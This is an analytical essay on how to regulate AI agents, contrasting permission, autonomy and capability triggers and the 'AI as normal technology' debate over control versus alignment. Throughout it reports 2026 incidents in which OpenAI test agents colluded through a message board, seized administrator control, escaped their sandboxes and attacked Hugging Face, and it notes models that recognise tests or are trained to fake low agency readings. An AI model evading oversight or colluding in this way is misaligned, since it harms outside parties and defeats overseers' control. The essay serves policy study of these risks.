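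Either the developer or an inspector with access to the model's internals could take these measurements. Boddy and Joseph expect readings from inside a model to be harder to fake than its outputs, but they have not yet validated the method. A developer could train a model to produce low classifier readings without changing its behavior. It could also use ordinary software to restart the model after every failure, so that the system keeps trying even though the model's readings might stay low. A chatbot that firmly refuses to help build weapons could also score high for rigid preferences, and making those preferences less rigid might make it easier to persuade.

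A third approach separates autonomy over goals from autonomy over means. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study funded by Microsoft, that only the human user sets an agent's goal, while the agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose how to reach it. They use this distinction to explain why a company may be unable to foresee or control what its agent does, and why regulation should also cover the developers and intermediaries who supply the agent.

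A regulator could turn this into a trigger by asking how many decisions about method the user leaves to the system. The company that deploys the agent could answer from its instructions and logs. It could also avoid the trigger by having an employee approve a plan so vague that it rules nothing out. The trigger would wrongly cover satnavs, which choose every turn on the way to a destination but cannot get around a safeguard. Goals and methods are also hard to separate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took assignments from one another, so one agent's method became another's goal.

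Regulators could instead base stricter duties on what a system can access and change. Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also want the agent's permissions enforced outside the model, so that the model's output cannot override them. This trigger is the easiest of the four to inspect, because an auditor can check passwords, spending limits and network routes without understanding how the model reasons.

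A trigger based on permissions can fail because the list of permissions may be wrong. A developer could leave out a connection, or divide permissions among several agents that can pass messages. OpenAI's agents would have looked fairly safe on such a list, since the software service they came to use as a message board probably seemed harmless. This kind of trigger therefore needs both an inventory and testers who try to get past the agent's restrictions.

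Some proposals classify systems by criteria that have little to do with safeguards. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) gives priority to how deeply a system is involved in human social life. Its lowest tier, "Confined Actors", could include a hacking agent that never talks to anyone, while a companion robot would rank higher. That may suit a regulator concerned about emotional dependence. The paper also suggests reassessing a system after major updates or about a year in use, which would be useful under any of these schemes.

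### The same model in two jobs

A large developer might train a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which a small manufacturer first uses as a chat assistant to answer questions about suppliers. The manufacturer then gives the same model a browser, the company's login details and a week to negotiate cheaper contracts. If the model takes an action every ten seconds, it will take about 60,000 in the week.

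| Trigger | As a chat assistant | With a browser, credentials and a week |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk use | Not met | Not met |
| EU systemic-risk model | Met | Met |
| California and New York thresholds | Met | Met |
| Company capability thresholds | Depends on the model's test results | Same results |
| Length of action sequences | One reply at a time | About 60,000 actions |
| Agency measured inside the model | Some reading | Perhaps higher, though the weights are the same |
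| Autonomy over means | Low, since the user decides what to do | High |
| Permissions | Can only write text | Can sign in, send messages and make commitments |

The model can now do far more harm, but none of the triggers in the first four rows changes. Its developer already has duties in both cases, and a good developer will have tested it with tools. But the developer may not know about the change, and the manufacturer that made it gains hardly any new duties under these three laws, apart from any EU requirement to tell suppliers that they are dealing with an AI. If the manufacturer had instead kept the plain chat assistant and asked it to rank job applicants, the EU's high-risk rules would apply once they take effect, even though the model could still only write text.

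## The case for treating AI as a tool

When the manufacturer gives its chat assistant a browser and a password, only the model's connections change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people can keep such a system under control with existing engineering methods if they decide what it can reach, without having to plan for it as an opponent. This is the best-developed case against treating AI as an adversary, and they have revised it since the incidents of 2026.

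### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades to appear. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its safety argument on a distinction between capability and power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. The paper accepts that AI will keep getting more capable, but argues that a capable system can do great harm only if it also gains power, and that people can prevent that. Researchers who doubt this put more effort into alignment, training a system to act as its developers and users intend.

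Narayanan and Kapoor would borrow most of their controls from older fields. Under the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a process when some measurement passes a limit, and designers can make important actions reversible. Auditors check a system before release, and monitors watch it afterwards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also applies an established method to AI. Analysts model the people and machines as one control structure and look for places where control could fail, which doesn't require deciding whether the machine wants anything.

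Most of the defences would be outside the model, because a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful task. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email no matter who or what wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prepare society to cope with surprises, a broader policy they call resilience. They oppose nonproliferation, which would keep powerful models in a few hands.

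"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system that takes orders too literally should therefore fail in minor jobs long before anyone gives it an important one.

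This is reassuring about a robot that behaves the same way in every job, but much less so about a model that can recognise a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI. They may be right, but Google's accidental penalty shows that developers can also make misconduct harder to see while trying to reduce it.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI creates risks even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies unusually strong government action. They count an intervention as more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses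 normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation required treaties, inspectors and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the leading models within months.

This is a good argument against trying to keep AI models scarce, but a weak one against requiring a company to contain its own agents during a hacking test. That requirement takes nothing away from anyone else and holds the company responsible only for its own actions.

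### Their view after the Hugging Face attack

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (September 2026) agree with security practitioners that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they no longer suggest that familiar methods will be enough as agents improve. They write that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that companies will keep up only if they invest in new research, in turning existing research into usable products, and in making their own staff use those products. They still expect extra money to do more good if it is spent on control rather than alignment.

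They also admitted that in the 2025 essay they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattacks. The risks in testing weaken their original argument most, because the paperclip robot example is comforting only if the robot's early trials are harmless, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a trial.

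A later incident makes the claim about known methods harder to assess. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had again reached the public internet when they were not meant to, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. This was the first such escape since OpenAI said it had taken preventive measures. OpenAI may have applied good methods badly, but if every escape counts as bad application, no incident could show that the methods are inadequate.

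The main reply from critics, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predates the incidents. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group agrees that control is valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, but doubts that it will hold against much more capable ones. A strong password stops an ordinary criminal but not a determined intelligence agency. Besides using cybersecurity, governments that face hostile agencies try to make sure their own staff aren't working for the other side, a precaution AI Futures compares to alignment.

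The group also rejects setting aside "speculative" risks. In early March 2020, nobody could be certain that the new coronavirus would spread everywhere as it had in Wuhan, and some people took this uncertainty as a reason not to prepare. The group thinks the boldest users, not the most careful ones, will determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy AI systems for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one survey already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

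The incidents of 2026 support the critics' point about the boldest users, because the agents that did the damage were running at a leading developer with some of its rules loosened. They are much weaker evidence about whether control will fail against far more capable systems. OpenAI's agents got past its repairs within days, as a clever opponent would, but they also left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read.

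### Does calling AI an agent excuse the company?

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described the attack as something "once seen only in science fiction". *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such language helps OpenAI, because if the agents acted on their own intentions, the company can present itself as the victim of a novel accident. *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026) adds that awe at what developers have built helps them attract funding.

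Nguyen and colleagues prefer the term "AI model hazards" for conventional safeguard failures that a company can be held accountable for. They count 64 days between OpenAI's first warning on 26 May and the end of its shutdown. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after partial repairs, it already knew from an alert that agents had gained administrator control of their message board. On 20 July it confirmed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, but it did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found one still running on 29 July.

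This timeline is strong evidence against OpenAI, but it is hard to interpret without assuming that the agents would respond to what the company did. A partial repair and a quick restart might be reasonable after a burst pipe. Here they were careless because the agents had spent weeks looking for ways to communicate and would probably look for another. An investigator who refused to consider the agents' behaviour would lose one of the best reasons for blaming OpenAI.

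The word "rogue" does suggest that nobody could have expected the attack. But saying that agents are known to look for ways around restrictions suggests that the attack was foreseeable, and puts more of a burden on whoever runs them. Regulators who want to hold companies responsible should therefore avoid the word "rogue", but they have no reason to avoid saying that agents look for ways around restrictions.

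### Seeing minds where there are none

People readily attribute intentions to objects. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and asked them to describe it. All but one described living beings, often including a bully and a pair of lovers. A regulator who relied on such impressions could impose adversarial rules on products merely because they have a friendly voice. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the terms people use for AI distort their understanding and misdirect public concern.

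Judging AI systems by how human they seem can lead people to mislabel tools as agents, but it can also lead them to overlook agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no faces or voices, and they exchanged text through a software service that few people outside OpenAI would have noticed. A rule based on appearance would have covered companion chatbots but missed these agents. Obstacle tests avoid both errors because they don't depend on appearance.

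Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, asks whether people should worry about groups of agents even without anthropomorphizing them. He recalls Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which thinks. On that view, a group can do something that none of its members could do alone, so a group of agents could be harmful even if no single agent has a mind.

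Some writers deny that the recent incidents involved rogue AI at all. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. They argue that a language model cannot, so what looks like rebellion is really a limit on how general its intelligence is. (Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft.)

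Even if that account of language models is right, it doesn't support treating them as tools. Safety planners have to prepare for a system that meets a locked door and keeps extending the plot without checking whether it should try to get in. The account also doesn't fit the OpenAI agent that refused to join the attack.

### What the safeguards cost

Adversarial safeguards can make a useful product slow or expensive. Published measurements of these effects are scarce, and the effects seem to differ a great deal between human approval, restricted permissions and isolation.

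Human approval takes too much time if it covers every action. The manufacturer's agent would take about 60,000 actions in a week. A person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, and might as well negotiate with the suppliers directly. If approval were needed only for actions such as making an offer or spending money, and these were one in a hundred, checking each for a minute would take ten hours. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to object to requiring approval for every action. Besides the time it takes, a person who has to approve thousands of harmless actions will probably stop reading them.

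Restricting an agent's permissions can reduce its performance much less. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, published a design called CaMeL, which plans an agent's work before the agent reads any outside text and then limits where each piece of data can go. On a standard set of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, an agent with these restrictions completed 77%, compared with 84% for one without them. CaMeL defends against outsiders who hide instructions in documents, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much restrictions would reduce the performance of an agent that looks for its own workarounds. Both agents are also now well out of date.

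Isolation can even save time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its coding agent made 84% fewer requests for permission when run inside a sandbox, since it could work freely on anything it couldn't damage. But isolation makes some tests less informative. A hacking test on a closed network is safer than one with internet access, but it is less like real use, and the model may more easily recognise it as a test.

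Precautions at the developer are probably the most burdensome. Chen said that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training, according to *Media Monitor*, and the company had also paused training of its latest models. These are large sacrifices for a company competing to release the next model, but they overstate the burden of early precautions because OpenAI was responding to an emergency. Isolating the software service properly in May would have been far less burdensome.

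The cost argument is therefore a good reason to omit some safeguards, such as having people approve every action, but not others, such as withholding passwords an agent doesn't need.

### Building only tools

Developers could avoid much of this expense if they built systems that answer questions and never act. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. A more powerful "tool AI" could likewise calculate which action would best achieve some aim and explain its reasoning and the likely effects, but it would not carry out the action as an agent would.

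The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. Waiting for a person to read and approve each suggestion takes time, so a company that lets its system act without approval would beat one that doesn't. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more effort on, while a system that only answers questions has to learn from whatever people give it.

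In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler offered a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Even improving AI could be divided among them. Some might act as agents, but only within narrow limits, and none would need broad goals.

OpenAI's hacking tests had some of these features. Each agent had a limited task and its own sandbox, yet hundreds of them pooled their work and attacked an outside company. That is a warning about relying on limited tasks, but it doesn't refute Drexler. He thought designers could prevent collusion by making systems differ from one another and restricting their communication, but OpenAI launched many similar agents and left them a way to exchange messages.

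*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, revived the idea of a system that doesn't act. It proposed a "Scientist AI" with one part that would develop theories to explain data and another that would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world. It could help scientists and also check agents built by other people. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

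This proposal is more realistic than asking everyone to build tools, because it assumes that agents will exist. One weakness is that any question-answering system can become part of an agent without being modified. Someone can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have a short program carry out the answer and report the result, and then ask again. The maker could have the system refuse such questions or limit who may ask them, but people who can download the system and run it themselves may be able to remove these restrictions.

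Events since 2016 have mostly supported Branwen. Chatbots at first only wrote text, but once models were good enough, the leading developers connected them to browsers and command lines and trained them to complete tasks. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in which Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team expected AI to "mostly function as a tool" and to be unable to work autonomously for long periods until it could match top humans at virtually everything. The prediction held for about six months. In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, but they accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working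 with little or no help for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

The spread of agents shows that developers won't give them up voluntarily while customers want them. But tools may still be the better choice for some jobs, and a law might be able to keep agents out of those jobs. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that technology has no built-in tendency towards full automation, and that researchers neglect systems that help people do their own work. A hospital, for example, can choose a system that suggests a diagnosis but cannot order treatment. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents remains useful for deciding what a system may do in a particular job, though not as a plan for the whole industry.

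### What the two sides still disagree about

Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" for something that people can keep under control. In safety rules, the word applies more narrowly, to something that will not find its own way around obstacles. A guard dog can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Its owner may have it firmly under control, but whoever builds its kennel should still assume that it will try to dig out.

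This difference in meaning explains how Kapoor and Narayanan could sign Asterisk's joint statement, which says that "people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned". Under the statement, nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence or give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems. It also calls for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and quick public disclosure of safety incidents. The 2025 essay had already included least privilege. The best-known advocates of treating AI as a tool therefore accept most of the precautions that would follow from assuming present systems are adversarial.

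Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with *AI 2027* about how likely AI systems are to work against their safeguards in future, and how bad that would be. In late 2025 its three forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, and they expected controls other than alignment to fail as systems went beyond that level. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect such AI soon, and thought the need to learn from the real world would slow its development.

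This hardly matters for measures that impose little burden, because under the break-even formula they are worth taking even when they will probably never be needed. It matters more for burdensome measures, some of which also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that openly available models would help society cope with ordinary AI risks but could make an uncontrollable system more dangerous, and that restricting models would do the reverse. A compromise could easily fail to address either kind of risk.

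Future incidents should help show who is right. Kapoor and Narayanan think this year's incidents support their view that AI will change gradually enough for people to react, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. But the Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system, and in late September the company was still reviewing logs going back to January. If investigators start finding serious damage months after agents caused it, there will be much less reason to expect that people can correct their mistakes in time.
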